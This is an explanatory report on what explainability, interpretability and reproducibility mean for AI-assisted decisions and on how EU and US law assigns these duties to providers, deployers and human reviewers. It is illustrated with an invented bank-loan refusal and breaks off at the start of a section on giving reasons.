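# Interpretability and reproducibility of AI decisions through human oversight: what these terms require and whether oversight delivers them

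## What do explainability, interpretability and reproducibility mean?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people monitor an AI system and can intervene in what it does. One form of oversight is human review of individual decisions, in which a reviewer checks an output of the system before or after it takes effect. AI systems contribute to decisions about loans, medical treatment, job applications and bail, and laws and policies on these systems often rely on a reviewer to keep the decisions understandable, repeatable and open to audit. Whether that reliance is sound depends partly on how reviewers perform and partly on what the terms mean. Engineers, psychologists and standards bodies use "explainability", "interpretability" and "reproducibility" in overlapping and sometimes contradictory ways, so two people can agree that a decision process must be interpretable but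 want quite different things from it.

An invented example, with illustrative figures, helps distinguish these terms. A woman applies to her bank for a loan of €12,000. The bank assesses applications with an AI system that it bought from a software company. In regulatory terms, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The system takes in her income, debts, payment history, address and time in her current job. It estimates a 23% chance that she will default and recommends refusal, because the bank's limit is 15%. A bank employee, the reviewer, sees the recommendation with a short explanation, looks through the file and confirms the refusal. The applicant wants to know why the bank turned her down. The reviewer needs to know how to interpret the 23%. An auditor who opens the file a year later wants to know whether the bank followed its own rules, and whether the applicant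 would get the same answer if she applied again with the same documents.

### Explainability

In the technical specification TS 6254, the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) define explainability as the property of an AI system that lets a given human audience understand the reasons for the system's behaviour. An explanation therefore has to suit its audience. A developer who wants to repair the credit model needs an account of its inner workings, which would mean nothing to most applicants. An applicant has more use for an account of things she understands and can change. ISO/IEC concede that an explanation for her may favour comprehension and control over faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches the process that produced the output. For example, the bank may give her good advice by telling her to pay down her credit card, even though some other item in her file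 contributed far more to the refusal.

Explainability also differs from transparency, which in the same specification means that the relevant people receive appropriate information about the system, such as its data sources, performance and limitations. A bank could publish all of this information without helping the applicant understand the decision in her own case.

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets four requirements for an explainable system. The system supplies reasons, its audience understands them, the reasons correctly reflect how the system reached its output, and the system operates only where its designers meant it to and where it has enough confidence in its answer. A system can supply reasons that everyone understands but that are wrong about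 the process. Phillips and colleagues also separate the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision. The bank's system might be right that the applicant would default but give a false account of how it reached that conclusion. An explanation could help the reviewer most when the system is wrong about the applicant but describes its process accurately, because the description can expose the mistake.

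### Two meanings of interpretability

"Interpretability" is harder to define, because two established usages conflict. Broniatowski's *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), also written for NIST, takes its definitions from experimental psychology. It defines an explanation as a description of the mechanism that led to an output, regardless of what the output means to the person who receives it. An interpretation gives the output's meaning in context by relating the output to the system's purpose and the user's goals and values, so that the user can decide what to do. Broniatowski's example is a car's "check engine" light. The explanation is that the car's programming detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

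Broniatowski bases this on a psychological claim that people form a detailed "verbatim" representation of numbers and a simple "gist" in parallel, and rely on the gist when they decide. For example, someone planning a day at the beach turns a precise probability of rain into "essentially no chance of rain". For the bank's reviewer, the explanation might be that the applicant's two missed payments and short time in her job pushed her estimated risk over the limit. The interpretation might be that nearly one in four applicants like her would fail to repay, and that the bank does not lend at that risk.

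Many machine learning researchers use "interpretable" differently, to describe a property of the model itself. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose definition Broniatowski quotes alongside his own, calls a model interpretable if its designers constrained its form to make it useful to someone or consistent with what people know about the field. A credit model, for example, might never assign a higher risk to a higher income when everything else stays the same. Rudin uses "explainable" for a black-box model with a second model built afterwards to explain it.

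ISO/IEC call this property "intrinsic interpretability", meaning that the model's own structure or content holds its criteria and decision process in an intelligible form. Access alone does not make a model intelligible, and the specification gives a structure of millions of parameters as an example that usually isn't. It therefore distinguishes an "opaque box", which lacks intrinsic interpretability, from a "closed box", from which outsiders can obtain only outputs. People call both "black boxes". A bank that holds a complete copy of a neural network has an open box that is still opaque. If a provider instead keeps a simple points table behind an interface, the box is closed to the bank, though the provider can easily read the table.

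A single requirement for interpretability cannot follow both the NIST usage and the machine-learning usage. Suppose the bank replaces its neural network with a table of points for income, debts and payment history. The reviewer can now add up the score by hand, so the model is interpretable in Rudin's sense. But he may still not know whether 412 points should worry him, in which case the output is not interpretable in Broniatowski's sense. Now suppose the bank keeps the neural network and tells the reviewer in plain words that nearly one in four such applicants default and that the bank's limit is 15%. The output now has a clear meaning, but the model is as opaque as before. The two usages also conflict when the reviewer reads the points table to see how a score arose. Rudin would call the table interpretable, while Broniatowski would say that the reviewer is looking for an explanation.

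ISO/IEC use "explainability" as the umbrella term and note that some circles call the same concept "interpretability". It is safest to specify each time what is to be interpreted. *Interpretability of the model* is how far a person can directly follow the model's own workings, and *interpretability of the output* is how far a person can tell what an output means for the task at hand. If a contract requires only "interpretability", the provider can deliver whichever of the two is cheaper.

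### Rationale and justification

A statement can be clear to its reader and true of the applicant but still wrong about how the machine reached its decision. The ISO/IEC specification distinguishes a *rationale*, which identifies causes that did affect the system's decision process, from a *justification*, which identifies sufficient reasons for choosing the decision without assuming anything about what affected the system. Causes include the value of a single factor, the interaction of two factors, and the absence of a step from the process. An *explanation* is either a rationale or a justification in a form that humans can understand, so the bank can truthfully call a text an explanation even when it is only a justification.

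Suppose the applicant's postcode contributed most to the 23%, but the reviewer does not know this. He opens the file, finds that repayments would take 43% of her income when bank policy allows 40%, and gives that as the reason for refusal. This is a sound justification, because it would support the refusal even if the AI system had never existed. But it is a false rationale for the system's recommendation, and an auditor who reads only the reviewer's note will never learn about the postcode. It is harder to say whether the note is a rationale for the reviewer's own decision. It is if he refused because of the repayments, but not if he accepted the recommendation and then searched the file for a reason to write down, and the note would look identical in either case. The distinction can matter in law. The US credit rule that Broniatowski quotes requires lenders to describe accurately the factors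 "actually considered or scored", so they must give a rationale.

An explanation can also predict the system's decisions without being faithful to how the system makes them. ISO/IEC call this predictive match behavioural accuracy. If the bank's heavily indebted customers happen to live in a few postcodes, a rule about debt could predict most refusals correctly even though the system relies on the address.

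Explanations also differ in scope. A *global* explanation describes how a model makes predictions in general, for instance by listing the rules or features that determine its outputs. A *local* explanation describes how it made a single prediction. "Missed payments raise the estimated risk and long employment lowers it" is global. "Without the two missed payments in spring, the estimate for this applicant would have been 14%" is local, and because the bank's limit is 15%, that estimate would have changed the recommendation. A reviewer deciding a single case mostly needs local explanations. Global ones can mislead him, because income may be the most important feature across all applicants and still have contributed nothing in a case where the income is average. An auditor who suspects that the system treats applicants from some postcodes harshly should start with a global explanation.

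### Three things that people call reproducibility

The word "reproducibility" came to AI from laboratory science, where it applies to experiments. Albertoni, Colantonio and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducibility of Machine Learning*, reviewed the terminology and found that authors use the same words for different concepts. They recommend reserving *reproducibility* for when an independent researcher obtains the same or reasonably similar results with the original data and experimental setup. *Repeatability* applies when researchers repeat their own experiment, and *replicability* when someone reaches consistent conclusions with new data or a different setup. They also distinguish reproducibility, which concerns the experiment, from *corroboration*, which concerns new evidence for a theory or hypothesis.

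All of this is valuable for science, but it provides little information about the decision on an individual applicant. For example, a provider might report that its credit model classifies 90 of 100 test applicants correctly, and an independent team might retrain the model on the same data and also get 90. The experiment is reproducible, but if the two models make their ten mistakes on different people, they disagree about 20 of the 100 applicants. "Reasonably similar" is a fair standard for an accuracy figure, but meeting it doesn't assure an applicant that both models would make the same decision.

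*Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), prepared for the European Commission by its High-Level Expert Group on AI, describes reproducibility as whether an AI experiment shows the same behaviour when repeated under the same conditions. Although "experiment" is a laboratory term, the demand for the same behaviour under the same conditions comes closer to what a bank or a court would want. They would want *output reproducibility*, meaning that the AI system returns the same output when someone runs the same input again under the recorded conditions. Those conditions include the model version, its settings and any random numbers it uses.

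Neither definition mentions the reviewer, although the system and the reviewer together produced the applicant's refusal. *Outcome reproducibility* means that the whole process, including the reviewer, reaches the same final decision when the same case comes up again. Output and outcome reproducibility can each occur without the other. If the system returns 23% on both Monday and Thursday, but the reviewer refuses the loan on Monday and grants it on Thursday, only the output is reproducible. If the system returns 22% and then 24%, both above the limit, and the reviewer refuses both times, only the outcome is reproducible. Testing the software alone can detect only variation in the output.

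### One property without the others

A decision can be reproducible even if there is no reason behind it, as in a lottery. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) discusses a program that gives every entrant a random number and lets the lowest numbers win. Each run produces different winners, so nobody can check a past draw by running the program again. The paper's solution is to record a *seed*, a short number from which a deterministic procedure computes every random value the program needs. Anyone with the seed, the program and the list of entrants can then replay the draw and get the same winners. The paper applies this idea to the US diversity visa lottery.

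Suppose the bank hands out the last 50 loans of a subsidised scheme this way. The applicant can reproduce her number exactly and confirm that she lost. She can also have a faithful rationale, which is that her number was too high. But there is no reason that concerns her income, her debts or anything else about her. The replay also doesn't show that the draw was fair, because someone who controls the seed can run the program until a friend wins and then record that seed. Kroll and colleagues point out that a computer can try thousands or millions of outcomes in minutes. They therefore suggest combining random values from several sources, including a number that the entrant picks.

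A neural network can be reproducible without being interpretable. With the same parameters, input and computing environment, it may return exactly the same output, such as 23%, every time, leaving aside the technical causes that sometimes make outputs vary. Its parameters remain unreadable however many times it is run. An exact repeat also cannot show that the output was right, since a mistake repeats just as reliably.

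Officials can have the opposite problem, making decisions that are explainable but not reproducible. A loan officer working without an AI system may refuse an application on Monday and record honest reasons that follow from bank policy. The next week, the same officer may give more weight to the applicant's steady job in an identical file and approve it, again with good reasons. Both decisions can be properly justified if the policy leaves room for judgement. This matters when a reviewer is expected to add both understanding and consistency. The bank's reviewer could guarantee that outcomes are exactly as repeatable as the system's outputs by confirming every recommendation, but he would then contribute nothing of his own.

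### Disclosure and auditability

Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. They therefore reject publishing the program as a shortcut to all these properties.

They argue that disclosure is not sufficient, first because most people cannot read code. Even experts often fail to predict what a program will do from its text, which is partly why a large industry exists to detect malicious software. Machine learning makes this harder because the code contains the learning method, while the decision rule comes from the data. Testing the program helps, but testers can try only a small share of the possible inputs, and a result for one input proves nothing about a slightly different one. If the system keeps learning from new cases, the published rule is out of date by the time anyone studies it. Most importantly,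 a published rule does not prove that the bank applied it to this applicant.

Disclosure is not always necessary either, because cryptography can let outsiders check a decision without seeing the model. The bank publishes a *commitment* to its model, a short string of data that reveals nothing about the model but prevents the bank from later claiming that it committed to a different one. It does the same for the applicant's data and for the result. A *zero-knowledge proof* then lets outsiders verify that the committed model, applied to the committed data, gives the committed result, while the model and her finances stay secret. If she sues, a court can order the bank to reveal what it committed to. Such proofs can also establish specific facts about a model, for example that a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's gender were different.

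These tools secure *procedural regularity*, meaning that an organisation makes its decisions under announced rules and applies those rules consistently. Kroll and colleagues state that the rules may still be bad. A bank that refused everybody from a certain postcode could still have procedural regularity. The proof also covers only the computation, which in the loan case ends with the recommendation. No sealed program produces the reviewer's decision, so cryptography can prove what he recorded and when, but not that he applied the same standard to this applicant as to the one before her.

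*Auditability* is a broader property, the degree to which an independent party can reconstruct and check a decision with the records and access available. Kroll and colleagues describe two kinds of auditing. In one, the auditor treats the process as a black box, feeds it inputs that differ in a single respect and compares the outputs, much as researchers once sent buyers of different race and gender to bargain with car dealers. This can reveal unequal treatment but little about its cause. In the other, the auditor reviews digital logs of what a computer did. These logs contain only what programmers thought to record, and someone can rewrite them, so careful operators restrict access to them or send them to a separate machine.

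To reconstruct the refusal, the auditor would need the version of the model used, the applicant's data as they were that day, the 23%, the explanation shown to the reviewer, and the reviewer's decision with his reasons. If only the explanation is missing, the auditor can rerun the system but still won't know what the reviewer saw when he agreed with it.

### Where the human stands

So far in the bank case, a person has decided on each file. The High-Level Expert Group on AI calls this *human-in-the-loop*, meaning that a person can intervene in every decision cycle, and adds that in many cases this is neither possible nor desirable. With a *human-on-the-loop*, people intervene in the system's design and monitor its operation. The bank's system might refuse and approve loans by itself while a small team monitors refusal rates and complaints and can halt it. A *human-in-command* oversees the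 system's activity as a whole, including its wider social and legal effects, and decides when and how to use it. At the bank, managers would fill this role by choosing whether the system handles personal loans at all and which records it must keep.

A bank can have people in all these positions at once, and they see different things. The reviewer may notice a letter from the applicant's employer that the system never received, but he is unlikely to notice that refusals cluster in one postcode, because each refusal looks defensible on its own. The monitoring team can see the cluster but never sees the letter. Managers may see neither, but their decisions about record-keeping largely determine what an auditor can find out later.

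Organisations often start measuring a reviewer's contribution with the *override rate*, the share of reviewed outputs that the reviewer changes or rejects. If the bank's reviewer handles 200 recommendations in a month and changes six, his override rate is 3%. That rate could mean that the system is nearly always right, or that the reviewer has *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated output and neglect evidence against it. To distinguish these explanations, the bank needs independent knowledge of which of the 200 recommendations were wrong.

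## What do laws and standards require?

At least two laws apply when a bank in the European Union refuses a loan on the advice of an AI system. They place particular duties on particular organisations rather than simply requiring an "explainable" or "reproducible" decision. A duty to keep records for regulators does little for an applicant who wants a reason, and an auditor gains little from a duty to train reviewers. Kirat, Tambou and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, compared legal and technical concepts and found that European and French legal texts use explainability in several senses. It is therefore more useful to ask what each provision enables people to do, and which people, than to rely on the term itself.

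### Logs under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists many of these uses, including assessing individuals' creditworthiness, so it covers the bank's system.

Article 12 requires that a high-risk system can automatically record events in logs throughout its lifetime. The logs must provide a degree of traceability that suits the system's purpose. They must cover events that help people recognise when the system presents a risk or has changed substantially, monitor it after it goes on the market, and monitor its operation. These functions serve the provider, the deployer and the regulators. Article 12 does not give the applicant a right to see the logs.

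The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Those logs must record at least the period of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, including credit scoring, the Act leaves the exact contents open. On a narrow reading, the bank's logs could therefore comply without identifying the employee who confirmed the refusal. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues instead that inputs, outputs and model versions alone do not satisfy Article 12 where people and AI systems work together on high-risk tasks, because many failures arise in how people delegate to the system and oversee it.

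Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer. Both must keep them for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. An auditor who opens the applicant's file after a year could therefore find that the software company has lawfully deleted its logs. The bank may have to keep its logs for longer because, under the Act, financial institutions must store them with the documentation that financial services law already requires.

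### A reviewer who can interpret and override

Article 13 is the closest the Act comes to requiring interpretability. The provider must make the system's operation transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The requirement concerns the output, so an opaque neural network can comply if the bank's staff can tell what an estimate of 23% means and when to distrust it.

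The provider must also supply clear and complete instructions for use. These cover the system's accuracy, its foreseeable risks and, "where applicable", its technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output. A provider whose system can generate explanations must describe that function, but the wording does not clearly require a provider to build one.

Article 14, on human oversight, also requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider builds the necessary measures into the system or identifies measures for the deployer to put in place. These people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware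 of automation bias, which the Act names explicitly.

Under Article 26, the bank, as deployer, must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and appoint suitable overseers. These overseers need "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (quoted in Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, *The EU AI Act*, 2026). An employee who can formally override a recommendation but has only two minutes for each file arguably lacks the support. Dennstädt and colleagues, who write about hospitals, cite an EU study in which only 26% of the hospital representatives surveyed felt ready for the Act's obligations.

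None of this requires anyone to check every output. Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, apply the Act to a system that sorts prostate scans. When the system is confident that a scan shows no significant cancer, its output becomes the final diagnosis, and radiologists review the remaining scans. For remote biometric identification, the Act does require two people to separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. It has no such rule for loans, so the bank goes beyond what Article 14 expressly requires when it has an employee look at each file.

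The Act also defines oversight by what people are able to do, and sets no target for how well they do it. It does not prescribe an override rate, a minimum time per case or the share of wrong recommendations that a reviewer must catch. Technical standards could supply these details, but they are late. Shojaei and colleagues found that guidance on human oversight and system updates remains limited.

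### The explanation owed to the applicant

Article 26 of the Act requires the bank to inform the applicant that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about her. Article 86, in the current text published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, gives her a right to a "clear and meaningful" explanation from the bank, as the deployer. This right applies if the bank based its decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

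The bank must explain what role the AI system played in the decision and what the "main elements" of the decision were. If the system recommended refusal and the employee confirmed it, the bank has to tell her so. If employees hardly ever depart from the system's recommendations, an honest explanation would include that too.

"Main elements of the decision" is more ambiguous. Suppose again that the applicant's postcode contributed most to the 23%, but the reviewer wrote that repayments would take too much of her income. The bank could present the repayments as the main element of its decision and omit the postcode's effect on the system's output. The wording of Article 86 does not clearly rule out such a justification. Dennstädt and colleagues read the duty more strictly, as covering the logic and main drivers behind a specific output, which would require a rationale.

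The purpose of the right favours the stricter reading, because an applicant who is told only about her repayments cannot contest the use of her postcode. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that an explanation under Article 86 must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. The Austrian social affairs ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* similarly says that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

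Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. According to an article from the research programme AlgoSoc, Article 86 may therefore have limited practical effect, because data protection law already contains an equivalent right.

### When the AI Act's duties start

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the sections of the Act containing Articles 12, 13, 14, 19 and 26. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The legislators cited late technical standards and member states' slowness in setting up the responsible authorities.

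Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, and the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* contains no exception for that chapter, so on paper the right to an explanation already applies. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The amended text does not expressly resolve this conflict.

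A transitional rule may matter even more to the applicant. If a high-risk system was on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Under the recitals of the Omnibus, a single unit sold in time protects later units of the same type and model. If the software company sells its credit system to one bank in 2026 and never significantly changes the design, it could keep selling that system after December 2027 without meeting the new requirements. Deployers are operators too, so on a literal reading the exemption would also free the bank from its duty to explain. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, but it has no end date for private banks.

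### Data protection law and the human signature

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and covers the bank's handling of the applicant's data. But its strongest provisions on automated decisions depend on how much the human reviewer actually does.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A human reviewer who takes part before the decision is made can therefore keep it outside Article 22. Where the article does apply, human review must be available afterwards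 as a remedy.

Article 15 gives the applicant access to her personal data. If the decision falls under Article 22, Article 15 also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences of the processing. These duties fall on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, which in the loan case is the bank.

European data protection authorities adopted guidance in 2018 under which human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the result. If the bank's employee approves every recommendation without considering the file, the bank cannot use his signature to avoid Article 22.

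The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in *SCHUFA*, case C-634/21, in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving such a score. When she asked SCHUFA about it, the agency told her the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

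The Court rejected that division and held that calculating the score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score almost always led to refusal of a loan. The Court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, there would be a gap in legal protection, because the agency would not have to give the applicant information about the logic behind the score and the bank generally would not have that information.

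If the hypothetical bank had received its 23% estimate from a credit agency, the ruling would apply almost directly. The Court did not decide a case like the bank's, where the bank runs the system itself and its own employee relies on the estimate. But the Court's reasoning makes it hard for a bank to cite an employee who follows nearly all recommendations as proof that a person made the decision. How often employees follow a recommended refusal would be relevant evidence, although it would not by itself prove that their review was only a formality.

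In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), the Court decided what the controller must then explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's creditworthiness insufficient. The Court held that such a person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles *actually applied* in using their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step in the calculation is not enough.

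This ruling requires a rationale that a layperson can follow. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. For example, the controller might tell the loan applicant that the estimate would have been 14% without the two missed payments. If the controller believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must submit the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests case by case.

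Human review affects the applicant's rights differently under the two EU laws. If the review is a formality, she can rely on the GDPR and on the detailed standard in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. If the reviewer really decides, the decision is no longer solely automated and her GDPR right to an explanation becomes uncertain. Article 86 of the AI Act can still apply, because it requires only that the bank based its decision on the system's output. The applicant may not know which situation she is in, since she cannot see how the reviewer worked.

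The GDPR provisions may change. In November 2025, the Commission proposed GDPR amendments in the same package as the AI Omnibus, but the Parliament and the Council were still negotiating them when the AI Omnibus took effect (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

### Specific reasons in US credit law

In the United States, the duty to explain a credit refusal applies whether a person or a machine made the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the lender refuses, it must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. It may not cite only its internal policies or her failure to reach a qualifying score.

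The reasons must be a rationale. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the lender must name every principal reason, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with her creditworthiness, but need not explain how or why it counted against her. For example, the lender can cite "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

An American notice can therefore be accurate but hard to understand, whereas the Court of Justice requires European controllers to give explanations that are both accurate and intelligible. However, American applicants get reasons whether or not a human took part in the decision.

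The commentary also requires lenders that combine a scoring system with human judgement to give reasons from the part of the process that the applicant failed. If the score led to the refusal, the lender must give the factors scored. If the application passed the scoring stage and an employee then rejected it, the lender must give the factors that the employee considered. If the score had caused the refusal, an American lender in the bank's position could not replace the postcode with the reviewer's note about repayments. The lender can follow this rule only if it can tell which part was responsible, and that is difficult when the employee sees the recommendation while reviewing the file.

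### Deterministic models in the draft Annex 22

In July 2025, the European Commission published a consultation draft of Annex 22, which would add provisions on AI to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice for medicines. The draft does not bind manufacturers, and any of its provisions could change in an adopted text.

The draft covers machine-learning models in *critical* applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. A camera system that decides whether to reject a vial could be one. For such uses, the draft accepts only models that are *static*, meaning they do not keep learning during use, and *deterministic*, meaning they return identical outputs for identical inputs. It expressly excludes generative AI and large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots.

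Manufacturers could still use generative models for non-critical tasks, provided that qualified and trained staff were always responsible for making sure the output is suitable for its purpose. The draft calls this a human-in-the-loop. Critical uses would require a deterministic model even if staff took on this responsibility.

Human review can also play a part in critical uses. If a manufacturer tests a model less thoroughly because an operator makes the final decision, the draft requires records of the operator's work and may require a check of every output. Under the draft, the system should also provide evidence on explainability by recording which features of the data contributed to a result during testing. Staff should then review whether those features are appropriate. A model that rejects vials because of a reflection in the glass would fail this review even though its results would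 be repeatable.

### Must anyone be able to reproduce the output?

Of these texts, only the draft Annex 22 expressly requires output reproducibility. Article 15 of the AI Act comes close by requiring high-risk systems to maintain consistent levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. But an updated credit model that is as accurate as its predecessor could meet that requirement and still give the same applicant a different estimate.

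The Act's definitions, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also allow an AI system to adapt after deployment. A provider can plan some changes in advance so that they do not count as a "substantial modification". The Omnibus does use the word "reproducible", but in a new ban on certain systems that generate intimate images without consent, where it describes a harmful result that the provider should have prevented.

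Requiring logs is weaker than requiring reproducibility, because a log can prove that the system returned 23% on a certain day without preserving the model needed to obtain 23% again. Article 18 of the Act requires the provider to keep its technical documentation for ten years, but a description of a model is different from a copy that still runs. Regulation B likewise generally requires an American lender to keep a consumer's application, the information the lender used and its statement of reasons for 25 months.

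*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* may put some indirect pressure on controllers to preserve old models, although the Court did not order them to. To tell the applicant what her estimate would have been without the missed payments, the bank has to calculate it, usually by running the same model on altered data. If the software company has since replaced the model, the answer will describe the new version rather than the one the bank applied. A controller that cannot run its old models will therefore find this kind of explanation difficult to give later.

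None of the texts requires outcome reproducibility. The bank would not breach these provisions merely because its reviewer refused the file on Monday and would have approved it on Thursday.

### The duties in the loan case

The table shows how the EU rules apply to the invented bank, assuming that the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems already apply and that no transitional exemption covers the system.

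| Duty | Duty-holder | Property |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12: enable automatic logging | Software company | Auditability |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26: keep the logs | Software company and bank, each for the logs it controls | Auditability |
| AI Act, Article 13: make outputs interpretable and supply instructions | Software company | Interpretability of the output |
| AI Act, Article 14: design the system for effective oversight | Software company | Human oversight |
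| AI Act, Article 26: appoint competent and supported overseers | Bank | Human oversight |
| AI Act, Article 86: explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Bank | Explainability |
| GDPR, Article 15: explain the logic actually applied, if the decision was solely automated | Bank | Explainability, in the form of a rationale |
| GDPR, Article 22: offer human intervention and a chance to contest, if the decision was solely automated and rests on contract or consent | Bank | Human oversight |

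The software company has most of the duties concerning how the system works, but only the bank is required to explain a decision to the applicant.

### Why the bank may lack the evidence

This division makes sense from the applicant's side. She applied to the bank, the bank made the decision, and she may never have heard of the software company. But another organisation may hold the facts she needs. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, describes AI-assisted decisions as chains of models, data sources, software services, business rules and human interventions, often controlled by different organisations. The organisation that must explain a decision often doesn't have the evidence to do so.

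Part of the problem is that business software, according to Piernot, often logs the inputs and outputs of an AI service but not the model version, configuration, thresholds or later processing that shaped a particular result. Providers also update or replace the models they host. If the applicant asks in autumn about a refusal in spring, the bank may have an accurate log of her data and the 23% estimate, but the log would not contain a reason for the refusal, and the bank may be unable to establish which model version produced the estimate.

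Dennstädt and colleagues argue that deployers can explain decisions because providers must design systems that can generate explanations. That would close the gap, but Article 13 does not clearly guarantee it. The article's phrase "where applicable" could allow a system that supplies a number and instructions but no reasons for individual cases. Even if the system does produce an explanation, a bank without access to the model has limited means of testing whether it is faithful.

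The Act requires some companies to share technical information, mainly with the provider. Under Article 25, a company that supplies components for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the provider the information and technical access it needs to comply. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty subject to fines. Market surveillance authorities can demand documentation and, under certain conditions, source code. After the Omnibus, authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authorities. The bank has no comparable general right to inspect the model, although it has to answer the applicant.

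A bank could become the provider, for example by putting its own name on the system or substantially modifying it. It would then take over the provider's duties and could demand information from its suppliers, but most banks buy such software because they do not want to develop it. Otherwise, before buying the system, the bank would need to secure by contract a record of the model version used for each decision, the factors behind each estimate and a way to rerun old cases.

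In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US federal agency that administers Regulation B, took the position that a lender cannot excuse missing or inaccurate reasons for refusing credit by saying its model is too complex or opaque. On that view, a lender that cannot find out why its system recommends refusing applicants should not use it to refuse them.

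## How is human review supposed to deliver them?

Many policies on AI treat the human reviewer as the safeguard that makes a system acceptable to use. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that people must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" oversight. The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act described human oversight, along with other mechanisms, as "strictly necessary" to reduce risks to fundamental rights and safety. Canada requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency's use of AI is likely to have a high impact. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a model helps child welfare workers choose which families to investigate. The county argued that the tool has "few,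 if any, unintended adverse effects" because its workers are willing to use their discretion.

Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, apply the same idea to bank loans. In their scenario, a loan officer or risk manager reviews the system's recommendations, considers exceptional circumstances such as a recent job change, and makes the final decision. They argue that oversight addresses opacity and bias and helps people detect and correct errors.

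The strongest version of the claim is that a competent reviewer makes up for what the system lacks in four ways: he understands the output even if nobody can read the model, gives the applicant reasons, corrects irregular results, and leaves a record that an auditor can check. Each of these depends on different facts about the reviewer and the bank.

### Understanding the output

A reviewer can make the output interpretable by working out what 23% means for the loan. He needs to know what the estimate measures, how often such estimates prove right, and for which applicants the system is unreliable. He must also explain the number to the applicant, who gains nothing from the reviewer's understanding if the refusal letter says only that the application was unsuccessful.

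Overseers often want to know more than what the output means. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked experts in psychology and computer science to check an AI system's grading of student tests. The participants had a sample solution and could see the points awarded, but they still asked what the system could do and how it reached its decisions. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. If they had known the system's weaknesses, they would have known where to look for errors.

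### Giving reasons

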